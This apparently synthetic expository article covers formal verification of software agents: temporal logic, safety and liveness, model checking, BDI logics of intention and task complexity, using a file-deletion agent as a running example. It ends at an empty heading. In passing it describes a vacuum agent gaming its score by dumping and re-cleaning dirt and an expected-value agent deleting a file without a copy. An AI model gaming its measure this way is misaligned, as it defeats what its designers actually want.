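# Formal Definitions of Agents and Rational Behaviour in the Verification of Autonomous Software Agents

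## What an agent is and what it means to verify one

Formal verification of software agents uses mathematical logic to establish that a program which acts on its own behaves as its designers require. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) defines verification as showing that an implemented system is correct with respect to its original specification. Verifying an agent requires the program text, a description of its environment, and a statement of acceptable behaviour exact enough for a proof or an algorithm to work on. The environment must be described because the same program can be harmless in one place and destructive in another.

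Temporal logic for programs is older than the interest in agents. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed a logic of time for programs such as operating systems, which normally run without halting. According to *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), Clarke and Emerson in the United States and, independently, Sifakis in France found an automatic way to check a finite system against a formula of such a logic in the early 1980s. Mainstream AI research paid little attention to building agents until the middle or late 1980s.

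### Weak and strong notions of agency

Researchers have never settled on one definition of "agent". Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey that later work still cites, separate a weak notion from a strong one. On the weak notion, an agent is a hardware or software system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
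- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative towards goals instead of only responding to events.

A background process on a computer can have all four properties. Under the strong notion of an agent, the designers also describe or build the system using concepts normally applied to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

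Wooldridge and Jennings answer the objection that attributing beliefs and goals to software is just anthropomorphism by asking whether the attribution is useful. It is coherent to describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants current, but the mechanical description is simpler, so nobody gains by doing so. For a complicated program, the mechanical description may be too long to use, and describing beliefs and goals can be the shortest way to explain or predict what the program does. In verification, a requirement such as "Never delete a file without believing that a copy exists" is easy to read, but nobody can check it until someone has specified which fact about the program makes "believes" true.

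The term "agent" is still used loosely now that many agents run on large language models. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found it applied to everything from single-step prompt-and-response systems to multi-step customer support. They define agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", and grade them by how much of the program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels the model picks a branch, then a tool and its arguments, then whether to continue, and at the highest level it writes and executes new code. They see the properties of the weak notion of agency in today's agents but are sceptical about the strong one, because such systems are not known to have mental states.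 The highest level is a particular problem for verification because a formal model starts from a set of possible actions, and an agent that writes its own code has no short list of them.

### Rational agents

In the "Intelligent Agents" chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent broadly, as anything one can view as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Its percept sequence is the complete history of what it has perceived. An outside observer supplies a performance measure, a standard for how well things have gone. For every possible percept sequence, an ideal rational agent takes the action with the highest expected score on that measure, given the evidence in the sequence and the agent's built-in knowledge.

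The word "expected" matters here because no designer could meet a specification that required an agent to take whichever action turns out best. A man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door falling from a passing airliner has still acted rationally.

The definition of a rational agent excludes almost nothing by itself, and nearly all its content comes from the performance measure. Wooldridge and Jennings point out in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages* that even a transistor is an autonomous rational agent if the only requirement is to maximise some valuation function. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it sucks up in a shift. It can maximise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. A better measure gives a point for each clean square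 at each moment, and the general advice is to score the state of the environment that one actually wants.

"Rational" has three senses in the literature on verifying agents. In Russell and Norvig's sense, an agent is rational if it maximises expected performance. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) refines this to "bounded optimality", which means running the best program that a machine of finite speed and memory can run. In logics of belief, desire and intention (BDI), an agent is rational if its beliefs, goals and intentions are coherent with each other and with its actions. In game theory, agents are rational if they play an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

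### Environments, agents and runs

The formal model behind most of this work has few parts. An environment is a tuple (E, e₀, Ac, τ). E is a set of states, e₀ is the state in which everything starts, and Ac is the set of actions. A run is a sequence that alternates states and actions:

e₀, a₀, e₁, a₁, e₂, …

The transition function τ takes a run that ends in an action and returns the set of states that may come next. If that set has several members, the environment is non-deterministic, and the agent does not control which one occurs. If the set is empty, the run is over. An agent is a function Ag from runs that end in a state to actions, so its choice of action can depend on the whole history. The possible runs of an agent in an environment are those in which each action is the one Ag returns and each new state is in the set τ returns. Verifying the agent means showing that this set of runs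 has some property.

Take an agent whose job is to free disk space by deleting a file, but only after copying it somewhere else. The environment has five states. In *start* the original exists and no copy does. In *copied* a good copy exists as well. In *failed* an attempt to copy has gone wrong and the original is still there. In *done* the original is gone and the copy survives. In *lost* the original is gone and there is no copy. The agent has two actions, copy and delete, and here τ depends only on the latest state and action:

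| State | copy | delete |
|---|---|---|
| start | copied or failed | lost |
| failed | copied or failed | lost |
| copied | – | done |
| done | – | – |
| lost | – | – |

A dash marks the empty set, which ends the run. Here are two possible runs:

1. start, copy, failed, copy, copied, delete, done
2. start, copy, failed, delete, lost

A careful agent copies in the states *start* and *failed*, and deletes only in *copied*. It can produce run 1 but never run 2. A hasty agent copies once and then deletes whether or not the copy succeeded, so it can produce run 2. When the disk works, both agents produce the same run (start, copy, copied, delete, done), so an observer could not tell which agent produced it.

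The textbook distinguishes this mathematical object, the agent function, from the agent program that implements it. The careful agent's program is a couple of lines, but its function is an infinite table because copying may fail any number of times before it succeeds.

What the agent can observe matters as much as what it can do. Suppose the copy command reports nothing, so that the agent sees only that an attempt has ended. Its history is then the same after a success as after a failure, so any function of that history gives the same action in both cases. If the agent ever deletes, some run ends in *lost*, and if it never deletes, no run ends in *done*. A better program cannot fix this, because the interface gives the agent no way to tell whether the copy succeeded.

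The example also shows that a rational agent can be unsafe. Suppose the designer gives one point for a file that no longer takes up space and subtracts 0.1 for each action. Deleting at once earns 0.9 and copying first earns at most 0.8, so an agent that maximises expected performance destroys the file on its first move. Adding a penalty of 100 for reaching *lost* usually prevents this, but not if copying is too unreliable. If each attempt to copy succeeds with probability p, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average and loses 0.1/p points making them. When p is below one in a thousand, that loss exceeds 100, and deleting without a copy is again the rational choice. Because expected performance is an average over runs, a large penalty lowers the score of bad runs but doesn't forbid them, which would take a condition that every run must satisfy.

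### Temporal logic

Temporal logic is a language for such statements. It takes simple facts that are true or false at each point of a run and adds operators for time. □p ("always p") means that p holds at every point from now on. ◇p ("eventually p") means that p holds now or at some later point. p U q ("p until q") means that q holds at some point and p holds at every point before it. Many versions also have an operator for the next point. Treating every run as infinite is convenient, so a run that ends is extended by repeating its last state forever.

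The rule for the file agent is "no deletion before a successful copy". Let "delete" be true at a point where the agent deletes. A natural first attempt is

(¬delete) U copied

where ¬ means "not". This is slightly too strong. It is false on a run in which copying fails for ever, even though the agent on that run never deletes anything, because "until" requires that a copy eventually succeeds. The rule as intended allows that run:

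((¬delete) U copied) ∨ □¬delete

where ∨ means "or". In this environment a shorter formula, □¬lost, is true on exactly the same runs, because deleting without a copy always leads to *lost* and nothing else does. The equivalence depends on the transition table. In an environment where some other program could also delete the file, the two formulas would come apart.

These formulas describe one run at a time, and an agent satisfies a formula if all its runs do. Branching-time logics can also distinguish what must happen from what may. Clarke and colleagues write AF p for "on every future, p eventually holds" and EF p for "on some future, p eventually holds". For the careful agent, AF done is false, since the disk might never work. But AG EF done is true, because from every point the careful agent can reach, some future leads to *done*. The hasty agent fails that test too, because there is no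 way out of *lost*.

### Safety and liveness

The rule about copying and the goal of finishing are different kinds of requirement. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both formally, treating a property as the set of acceptable infinite sequences of states.

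A property P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite prefix that cannot be extended to a sequence in P. A violation therefore happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. For example, once the file agent has entered *lost*, □¬lost is false however the run continues.

P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to a sequence in P, so no finite sequence rules out the good thing. The property ◇done is a liveness property even though an agent in *lost* can never get to *done*, because the definition ranges over all sequences of states, including those that this particular environment rules out.

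Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The strong "until" formula, for example, combines the safety property that no deletion comes before a successful copy with the liveness property that a successful copy eventually comes. The agent controls only whether the safety property holds.

A finite log can show that an agent has broken a safety property, but not that it has broken a liveness property. Even if the careful agent has failed to copy a thousand times, it could still succeed later, so the log doesn't refute "eventually done". An operator who wants to detect failure from a log can add a deadline, such as "done within ten attempts". This makes the requirement a safety property, because ten failed attempts are enough to show that the agent has broken it.

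Liveness also tends to depend on assumptions about the environment. The careful agent satisfies ◇done only under a fairness assumption, for example that an agent which keeps trying to copy will eventually succeed. A liveness proof for a deployed agent is about as reliable as the fairness assumption it uses.

### Testing, model checking and proof

Running an agent many times is the simplest way to check whether it keeps a rule, but it is not enough. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* gives the classic argument. A computer at his university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, but trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testing the circuit as a black box can therefore cover only a negligible fraction of its inputs, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. In Dijkstra's famous formulation, testing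 can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The same problem arises with the hasty agent. If copying fails once in a thousand times, a hundred trials will show no failures about nine times out of ten.

Dijkstra's remedy is to look inside the box, and model checking is one way to automate this. The checker takes a finite model and a temporal formula and exhaustively searches the model's states. To check □¬lost for the hasty agent, it begins with *start* and repeatedly adds every state the agent can reach in one more step. Copying adds *copied* and *failed*. The agent deletes in both states, which adds *done* and *lost*. The formula is therefore false, and the checker prints a run that violates it: start, copy, failed, delete, lost. Clarke and colleagues report that some people use model checkers only for these counterexamples. For the careful agent, the search adds *copied* and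 *failed*, then *done*, and then finds no new states. It never reaches *lost*, so □¬lost holds on every run of the model, however long.

To check AF done, the checker works backwards from the goal. It begins with the set {done} and repeatedly adds each state whose successors are all already in the set. For the careful agent, it adds *copied*, because deleting there leads only to *done*. It cannot add *failed*, because *failed* is one of its own successors. It therefore cannot add *start* either, so the formula is false, and the counterexample is the run in which the disk fails forever.

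All this is automatic, and the time needed to check a branching-time formula grows only in proportion to the size of the model. But models grow quickly. If the agent manages n files and each is in one of five states, the model has 5ⁿ states. Eight files give 390,625 states, well under the million or so that simple enumeration can handle. Thirty files give nearly 10²¹. Clarke and colleagues call this state explosion, and much of the research since the 1980s has tried to control it. Symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states by compact formulas, first handled systems with more than 10²⁰ states and later, with refinements, more than 10¹²⁰. Bounded model checking looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length. It is very good at finding bugs, but finding none does not by itself rule out longer counterexamples.

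Deductive proof avoids enumeration. Pnueli's rule for proving that a property always holds is induction, which requires showing that the property is true at the start and that every possible step preserves it. The careful agent deletes only in *copied*, and deleting there leads to *done*, so no step takes a file into *lost* from another state. Each step touches one file, so the argument holds for any number of files. Proving liveness requires a different argument, based on a number that falls at every step and cannot fall for ever. If the disk can fail at most k more times, the careful agent needs at most k + 2 further actions to finish one file: k failures, one successful copy and one deletion. Every action lowers this bound by at least one, so the file must eventually reach *done*.

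Finding such arguments has been the laborious part of proof. According to *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024), the deductive method describes all possible executions of an agent system by a logical formula and then tries to derive the required property from it, often with a person guiding the prover. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists automation among the main attractions of model checking because it makes the method relatively easy to use. But *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) rates the assurance from theorem provers as unrivalled, because they can produce a fully rigorous formal proof and model checkers do not.

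Testing has the advantage over both of exercising the real system. Model checking and proof usually apply to a model, and the result carries over only if the model leaves out nothing that matters. In the file example, *copied* means that a good copy exists. But a real copy command may report success while the data is still in memory, and a power cut at that moment destroys it. The real system can then go from *copied* to *lost*, a transition missing from the table, so the file can disappear even though every proof above is correct. Extra behaviour in a model is much less dangerous. If a model allows everything the real system can do and more, any rule that holds on all runs of the model also holds in reality, and the worst outcome is a false alarm. Program model checking is one way to narrow the gap, because it replaces the abstract model with the actual code, as *Towards a Framework for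 Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) explains. An agent's code doesn't describe power cuts, so the environment must still be modelled.

The specification can also be incomplete. For example, a program that never runs satisfies "no deletion before a successful copy". Clarke and colleagues note that a machine can check whether a set of requirements is consistent, but that there is no consensus on what would make the set complete. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* observes that neural network components typically have no specification at all, even where the system around them has one.

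## Beliefs, goals and intentions as a logic of rational behaviour (1987 to 2005)

The theory behind the logics of belief, desire and intention comes from philosophy. Most philosophers had explained action by belief and desire alone, saying that people do what they believe will get them what they want. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that this account leaves out intention, which cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires.

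### Intention as commitment

An intention controls what someone does, while a desire may only influence it. As Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) explain in *BDI Logics*, someone who intends to lecture in Amsterdam tomorrow packs a laptop and cancels other plans, while someone who would merely like to may do nothing at all. Intentions also have inertia. People don't have time to work out the best plan at every moment, so they settle on one and keep to it unless something goes wrong. An intention also narrows later reasoning. Once the lecturer has decided to drive, they can ignore train timetables, and they rule out most options that clash with the plan without weighing them.

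On Bratman's account, an agent abandons an intention when it has achieved what it intended, believes that achieving it is impossible, or has given up a further intention that this one served. These conditions are the most useful part of the theory for verification because they come close to specifying when an agent may stop trying. But Bratman gave no formal semantics, so nobody could yet prove anything from them.

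### Intention defined from belief and preference

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, wanted principles that could serve as specifications for artificial agents and also approximate a theory of human action. They defined intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action. Meyer and colleagues call this surprising, given how strongly Bratman had argued against reducing intention to anything else.

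The definition uses possible worlds, each of which is a complete history, a single line of events. An agent believes p (written B p) if p is true in every world compatible with its beliefs. From those worlds it selects the ones it prefers, and Pref p means that p is true in all of the selected worlds. In the slightly simplified version that Meyer and colleagues give, intention takes three steps:

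- AGoal p = Pref ◇p ∧ B ¬p
- PGoal p = AGoal p ∧ (AGoal p U (B p ∨ B □¬p))
- Intend p = PGoal p ∧ B ◇(the agent performs some action after which p holds)

An agent has p as an *achievement goal* if it prefers that p eventually be true and believes p is false now. The goal is *persistent* if the agent keeps it until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true. The agent *intends* p if p is a persistent goal and the agent believes that an action of its own will eventually bring p about.

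Cohen and Levesque's full definition also lets the agent drop a goal for some other, unspecified reason. For example, a student who has forgotten the dormitory key plans to climb the wall, but abandons the plan when another student opens the door, even though the first student has not climbed the wall and still could.

Suppose the file-deletion agent intends *done*, the state in which the original is gone and a good copy survives. It has to keep this goal however many copies fail, as long as it believes success is still possible. If it is going to give up after three failures while believing that a fourth attempt might work, by this definition it never had a persistent goal. Whether it has an intention now depends on what it will do later, so an inspector cannot determine the intention from the program's present state. KARO, another logic that Meyer and colleagues describe, avoids this by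 giving the agent an agenda and explicit actions for adding and removing commitments. The agent cannot remove an action from the agenda while it still intends that action for some purpose, which is a condition on its present state.

A different problem arises if the copy command gives no output. The agent may believe that no copy exists yet and that it will never find out whether one exists. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, the agent can still have the copy as an achievement goal, even though it will never have grounds for dropping it. According to Meyer and colleagues, Herzig and Longin solved this by changing the goal from "p will be true" to "the agent will believe p". An agent that expects never to find out whether p is true cannot have that goal.

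### Intention as a basic attitude in branching time

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, stayed closer to Bratman. They treated intention as an attitude as basic as belief and goals, where goals are mutually consistent desires that the agent has chosen. They also replaced the single line of events with a tree that has one past and many possible futures.

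The tree separates what the agent doesn't know from what it can choose. If the file agent cannot tell whether its backup disk is unreliable or dead, it has two belief worlds, one for each case. Within each world, the branches represent its options, such as copying or deleting. Successful and failed attempts also get different branches, because even a failed attempt changes the world. In Rao and Georgeff's example, a thief who tries to rob a bank and fails is in a different position from both a successful thief and one who never tried.

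B p is true if p is true in all of the agent's belief worlds. Goal p and Intend p are defined the same way over the agent's goal worlds and intention worlds. Each of these sets of worlds can change from one moment to the next. Rao and Georgeff write "inevitable" where Clarke and colleagues write A (on every future), and "optional" where they write E (on some future).

The three sets of worlds are linked. Every belief world must contain a goal world, which is the same tree with some branches cut away, and every goal world must contain an intention world in the same sense. The agent gets from what could happen to what it wants by cutting branches, and from there to what it will pursue by cutting more. Among the axioms that Rao and Georgeff adopt are:

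- Goal(E p) → B(E p): the agent has an option as a goal only if it believes the option exists.
- Intend(E p) → Goal(E p): it intends only options that are among its goals.
- Intend(does a) → does a: if it intends a single basic action, it attempts that action.
- Intend p → A◇¬Intend p: it holds no intention for ever.

None of these determines how long an intention should last. Rao and Georgeff treat that as a separate matter, a *commitment strategy*, and define three. Let J stand for Intend(A◇p), the intention that p should eventually hold on every future:

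- blind commitment: J → A(J U B p)
- single-minded commitment: J → A(J U (B p ∨ ¬B E◇p))
- open-minded commitment: J → A(J U (B p ∨ ¬Goal E◇p))

A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent can also drop the intention when it no longer believes success is an option, and an open-minded agent can also drop it when success is no longer one of its goals. "Until" is weaker here than in the usual definition, because J U q is also true if J holds forever and q never becomes true.

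### What each strategy does when copying keeps failing

Suppose the file agent intends *done* and every attempt to copy fails.

A blindly committed agent keeps trying for ever. Under the axioms, intending *done* implies having it as a goal, which implies believing that it is possible. Since the agent cannot drop the intention, it must go on believing that the disk might work, whatever the evidence. Rao and Georgeff combine blind commitment with the axiom that no intention lasts for ever to prove that, on every future, the agent will come to believe it has succeeded. If all its beliefs are true, it will succeed on every future. But the file agent's environment includes a future in which the disk never works, so an agent that meets all these conditions cannot exist there. A designer who adopts the axioms has therefore assumed that the disk eventually works. This is the same fairness assumption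 that a liveness proof needs, but here it is hidden in a theory of rational agents.

A single-minded agent gives up sooner than Cohen and Levesque's agent. It can drop its intention when B E◇done becomes false, which happens as soon as *one* of its belief worlds has no future that reaches *done*. The axioms force it to do so once it stops ruling out that the disk is dead, even if it isn't sure. Cohen and Levesque's agent must be certain that it will never succeed, because its condition is B □¬done. Neither condition specifies how many failures should change the agent's mind. That depends on how the agent revises its beliefs, which Rao and Georgeff leave open, so "the agent gives up eventually" is a liveness property that no log of failures can refute.

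An open-minded agent can stop for any reason that a single-minded one can, because it cannot have a goal that it believes may be impossible. It can also stop for reasons unrelated to whether the goal is possible. If the user installs a bigger disk and no longer needs the space, the agent can drop the goal and leave the original file where it is, even if it is confident that the next copy would work.

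What none of the strategies does is forbid the agent to delete the file without a copy. The axiom that links intention to action only works in one direction: an agent must attempt the basic actions it intends, but it may also do things that it doesn't intend. A single-minded agent can delete the original after its third failed copy, see that *done* is now out of reach, and drop the intention exactly as its strategy allows. Commitment is about how long an agent pursues a goal, and safety needs its own rule, for example

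A□(delete → B copied)

with the further condition that the agent believes *copied* only when a good copy exists.

Rao and Georgeff were dissatisfied with their first theorems. The proofs do not use the link between intention and action, so the conclusions hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. For single-minded and open-minded agents, the theorems also assume that success stays an option, or a goal, until the agent believes it has succeeded, which the agent cannot ensure. A further theorem covers a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and keeps its relevant beliefs while doing so. Such an agent comes to believe that it has succeeded, and it has succeeded if its beliefs are true. They describe this setting as a world free of surprises, which excludes cases such as a disk that turns out to be dead.

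Branching time does solve one old puzzle about commitment. A rescuer intends to save a girl called Little Nell, is confident of success, concludes that she will be safe, and so drops the intention to save her. If time is linear, it is easy to write axioms that permit this. If time branches, the rescuer believes only that she is safe in at least one possible future, and so has no reason to drop the intention.

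### Logical omniscience and side effects

In both logics, B p means that p is true in all the agent's belief worlds. The agent therefore believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of its beliefs, which makes it a better reasoner than any program. This problem is called *logical omniscience*. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge it and mention a partial repair, a weaker semantics due to Brian Chellas that drops both the rule that agents believe all valid formulas and the axiom that closes their beliefs under implication. However, they keep the standard semantics.

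Omniscience can make a proof about a real agent wrong. Suppose the file agent has stored "the backup disk is full" and "a full backup disk truncates copies". In the logic, it therefore believes that its copy is truncated, and a proof might rely on this belief to show that the agent will not delete the original. But if the program only checks whether the entry "copy truncated" is in its database, it will not find it and will delete the original. *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs* therefore argues that the logic of belief should follow the implementation. An agent's beliefs can be closed under consequence if its program contains a full logical reasoner, but should not be if the program only matches stored facts.

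The side-effect problem concerns goals and intentions. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts doesn't therefore intend to be in pain, and a logic of intention shouldn't imply it. Cohen and Levesque select all of an agent's preferred worlds from the worlds it believes possible, so the agent must prefer whatever it believes to be true. Their definition of intention blocks the inference to intending pain in general, but Rao and Georgeff object that this is only because the patient might later stop believing that the filling will hurt. The problem remains for a patient who never stops believing it.

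Rao and Georgeff's own solution requires every belief world to contain a goal world, but allows further goal worlds that lie in no belief world. In one of these, the patient has the filling and feels no pain. Pain is therefore not a goal, because it does not occur in every goal world, however firmly the patient believes that it will come. The drawback is that the agent's goals are partly defined by worlds it considers impossible. Goals also remain closed under implications that are themselves goals, so the agent is still omniscient about its goals.

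Meyer and colleagues describe another repair, replacing the relations between worlds with neighbourhood structures. This blocks the inference from filling to pain, but it also lets an agent prefer "p and q" without preferring p. That is awkward for the file agent because *done* is a conjunction. The agent could prefer that the original is gone and a copy survives without preferring that a copy survives.

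For verification, these solutions weaken any rule about what an agent intends. The hasty agent satisfies the rule "never intend to lose data" because it intends to free disk space and doesn't intend the loss, though it may well foresee that the file could be lost. A useful rule has to refer to what the agent does, or to what it believes when it acts.

### Checking a model, and where the model comes from

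To be practical for verification, a logic must also allow properties to be checked quickly. Rao and Georgeff (1993), in *A Model-Theoretic Approach to the Verification of Situated Reasoning Systems*, studied how long it takes to decide whether a given model of an agent has a given property. They found that this takes linear time for one of their logics and polynomial time for another, and called the results encouraging for practical use.

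The polynomial result requires each world to have only finitely many points in time, as La Torre and Parlato (2020) point out in *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities*. This suits a decision tree but excludes programs that run indefinitely, and even the careful file agent, because copying may fail any number of times. La Torre and Parlato instead describe each world by a finite state machine, which can run for ever, and the changing beliefs, desires and intentions by finite automata. Checking is then PSPACE-complete, which means that it needs only polynomial memory but no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

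Their own algorithm takes time exponential in the number of worlds because it tracks the state of every world at once. Ten worlds with five states each give 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million. The prototype checked some small examples in less than a second each, all based on a robot that fetches beer and answers the door. The robot is unsure whether there is beer in the refrigerator and whether anyone is at the door, which gives four belief worlds. In this model, whenever the robot believes there is beer, it brings back a can in at least one future but not in all.

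All these algorithms require someone to supply a model containing the agent's belief, goal and intention worlds. Suppose two engineers model the same file-deletion program. One decides that the program believes *copied* after every attempt to copy, and the other that it does so only after a success report. The rule "delete only if you believe a copy exists" can then hold in one model and fail in the other, and the logic does not determine which engineer is right.

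Wooldridge's *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (2000) turned this into a general requirement. A theory of agency is *computationally grounded* if it can be interpreted in terms of a concrete computational model. Without such an interpretation, Wooldridge argues, nobody can claim that the theory expresses properties of real multi-agent systems. Rao and Georgeff's possible worlds don't meet this requirement on their own. *Observation-based Model for BDI-Agents*, by Su, Sattar and colleagues, likewise objects that the 1993 work gave no method for generating models from actual systems, so its techniques were hard to apply to them.

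Rao and Georgeff (1995) report that many system builders saw little practical relevance in logics that had no complete axioms and no efficient algorithms. Rao and Georgeff therefore gave up some of the theory's expressive power and built a simpler BDI interpreter, an approach later developed in agent programming languages.

### Knowledge in interpreted systems

Knowledge already had a grounded definition. In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) proposed that what a machine knows depends on how its state relates to the state of its environment over time. The machine can know a fact without storing a sentence that expresses it or being able to derive one. Joseph Halpern and colleagues developed *interpreted systems*, which make this definition exact for any number of agents.

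A *global state* is a tuple (sₑ, s₁, …, sₙ), where sₑ is the state of the environment and sᵢ is the local state of agent i, meaning everything that the agent has access to at that moment. A run is a sequence of global states, and a system is a set of runs. Two points in these runs look the same to agent i if its local state is the same at both. Then:

Kᵢ p is true at a point if p is true at every point, in any run of the system, that looks the same to agent i.

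The program and its environment determine the possible runs, and the runs determine what each agent knows, so the modeller does not have to choose an accessibility relation. If the copy command reports success or failure correctly, the file agent's local state after a success report occurs only when a good copy exists, so the agent knows *copied*. If the command reports nothing, the agent never knows *copied*, and it can follow the rule "delete only if you know that a copy exists" only by never deleting.

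Knowledge in this sense depends on the environment as much as on the program. Once the model allows for a power cut after a success report, the agent no longer knows *copied*, even though its code is unchanged. This is useful in a safety argument because it shows that the claim "the agent knows" relies on a list of everything that can go wrong.

The agent is still logically omniscient, but this is less of a problem if the definition is only a tool for the designer. Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI*, distinguish between a logic that an agent reasons with and one that a designer uses to reason about the agent. In the designer's logic, "the agent knows p" means that the agent's local state guarantees p. The program might never compute p, so the designer still has to show that the program acts on this information.

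### Why belief, desire and intention were harder to ground

Kᵢ p always implies p, because p must hold in every state the agent can't distinguish from the actual one, including the actual state itself. Beliefs can be false, so the set of states used to define belief must be allowed to exclude the actual state. Desire and intention raise a further difficulty, since an agent's observations don't determine which futures it wants. Su and colleagues suggest that earlier grounded logics left these attitudes out because the attitudes don't obey the axioms that knowledge does.

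Their own proposal represents each attitude as a set of runs. K is the set of all runs of the system. Each agent has a set B of runs that it considers possible, a set D of runs that it desires, and a set I of runs in which it acts on its intentions. D must lie inside B, and B inside K. The only constraint on I is that it lies inside K, because an agent can carry out its intentions and still end up with something it neither wanted nor expected. The agent believes p if p holds at every point on a run in B that the agent cannot distinguish from the present point. Desire and intention are defined in the same way, using D and I in place of B.

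In one dangerous case, this definition makes an agent believe every statement. Suppose B contains only runs in which copying works, and then the copy command reports an error. No point in B looks like the present one, so every statement is trivially true of all such points, and the agent believes *copied*. It can then delete the file and still obey the rule "delete only if you believe a copy exists". Su and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can have inconsistent beliefs, and suggest giving each agent several sets of runs in order of priority. The agent uses the first set compatible with what it observes. With a second set in which copying can fail, the file agent would believe *failed* after the error.

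The dentist problem also returns in part. Since D lies inside B, an agent "desires" whatever it believes, so a patient who desires a filling and believes that it will hurt also "desires" the pain. Su and colleagues read the desire operator more weakly, as meaning that the agent's goal implies p. This reading makes the result harmless, but it is not quite the notion of desire that Rao and Georgeff wanted to capture.

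The model can come from a program. Su and colleagues built a prototype checker and tested it on two robots that clean a grid of nine squares. The first robot searches for dirt according to its beliefs and calls the second to help whenever it finds some. At the start it believes that three squares are dirty, but one of them, square (2,1), is clean. On a 2.4 GHz desktop PC, the checker took 0.68 seconds to confirm that whenever the first robot believes square (3,3) is dirty, both robots eventually go there and clean it. It took 0.60 seconds to refute the claim that once the robot intends to go to (2,1), it will eventually clean that square. The claim fails because the robot may arrive and find nothing to clean.

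The programmer had written each robot as a module with separate parts for its beliefs, desires and intentions, and the checker derived the three sets of runs from those parts. An ordinary program doesn't have such parts. Its runs and local states still determine what it knows, but someone would have to decide what its beliefs, desires and intentions are before a checker could verify any claims about them.

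## Tasks, environments and what can be decided about an agent (1995 to 2006)

A designer can specify an agent's task without mentioning its beliefs or intentions, by listing the states it must reach and the states it must avoid. Around 2000, researchers at the University of Liverpool returned to the basic model of environments, actions and runs, and asked how hard it is to determine whether an agent can carry out its task. Wooldridge (2000) distinguished two kinds of task. An agent succeeds at an *achievement task* if every one of its possible runs passes through one of a given set of goal states, and at a *maintenance task* if none of its possible runs enters any of a given set of bad states.

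Stewart's *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* gives an everyday example of each kind of task. An achievement task is for a program that searches the Internet for some data to report soon whether it has found it. A maintenance task is for a web crawler never to get access to data for which it lacks clearance. In branching-time notation, the achievement task is AF goal and the maintenance task is AG ¬bad. A maintenance task is therefore a safety property. An achievement task is a liveness property, unless the number of actions is limited, which makes it a safety property.

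### Does any agent work, and does this one?

The *agent design problem* is to decide whether any agent exists that carries out a given task in a given environment. The *agent verification problem* is to decide whether a particular agent does so. If no such agent exists, rewriting the program is pointless, and the engineer has to change the environment, the interface or the task.

Stewart describes agent design as a game. The agent chooses the actions, the environment chooses among the outcomes that the transition function τ allows, and a suitable agent exists exactly when the agent has a winning strategy. The environment may have no goals, but it can be treated as an opponent because a guarantee about every run has to hold even if each outcome is the worst possible.

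For the file-deletion agent, the maintenance task is to avoid *lost*. The design problem can be solved by starting with all the other states and removing any state in which every available action might lead outside the set. In *start* and *failed* the agent can copy, and in *copied* it can delete, which leads to *done*. No state is removed, so a suitable agent exists.

This assumes that the agent has to keep acting. Stewart's definition lets an agent stop at any time, which, read literally, makes maintenance trivial, because an agent that stops immediately never enters a bad state unless it started in one. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003), in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, require an agent to keep choosing allowable actions until the run ends, and Stewart's maintenance results need the same rule. Under that rule, the careful agent is the only one that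 avoids *lost*, because in each state it has only one action that isn't fatal.

The achievement task is to reach *done*. The computation now starts with {*done*} and adds any state that has *some* action whose outcomes all lie in the set. It adds *copied*, because deleting there always leads to *done*. It never adds *start* or *failed*, because in both states copying may lead to *failed* and deleting leads to *lost*. So no agent can guarantee reaching *done* from *start*.

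If each attempt to copy fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others, this verdict is too strict for most purposes. Three attempts all fail with probability 0.1³, so an agent that may try three times gets its copy with probability 0.999. With no limit on attempts, it eventually succeeds with probability 1. But the run in which every attempt fails still exists, and it refutes the claim that the agent succeeds in every run. In their course notes, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) follow Russell and Norvig in calling an environment *stochastic* when it has probabilities like these.

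The 0.999 also assumes that attempts fail independently. Suppose one disk in a hundred is dead and each attempt on the others fails a tenth of the time. Three attempts then succeed with probability 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989, and further attempts cannot raise this above 0.99.

Another way to relax the task is to require only that *at least one* run reach a goal, which Stewart calls optimistic design. This is a poor standard for safety because the hasty agent, which copies once and deletes regardless, has at least one run that reaches *done* and at least one that avoids *lost*.

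### How hard design is

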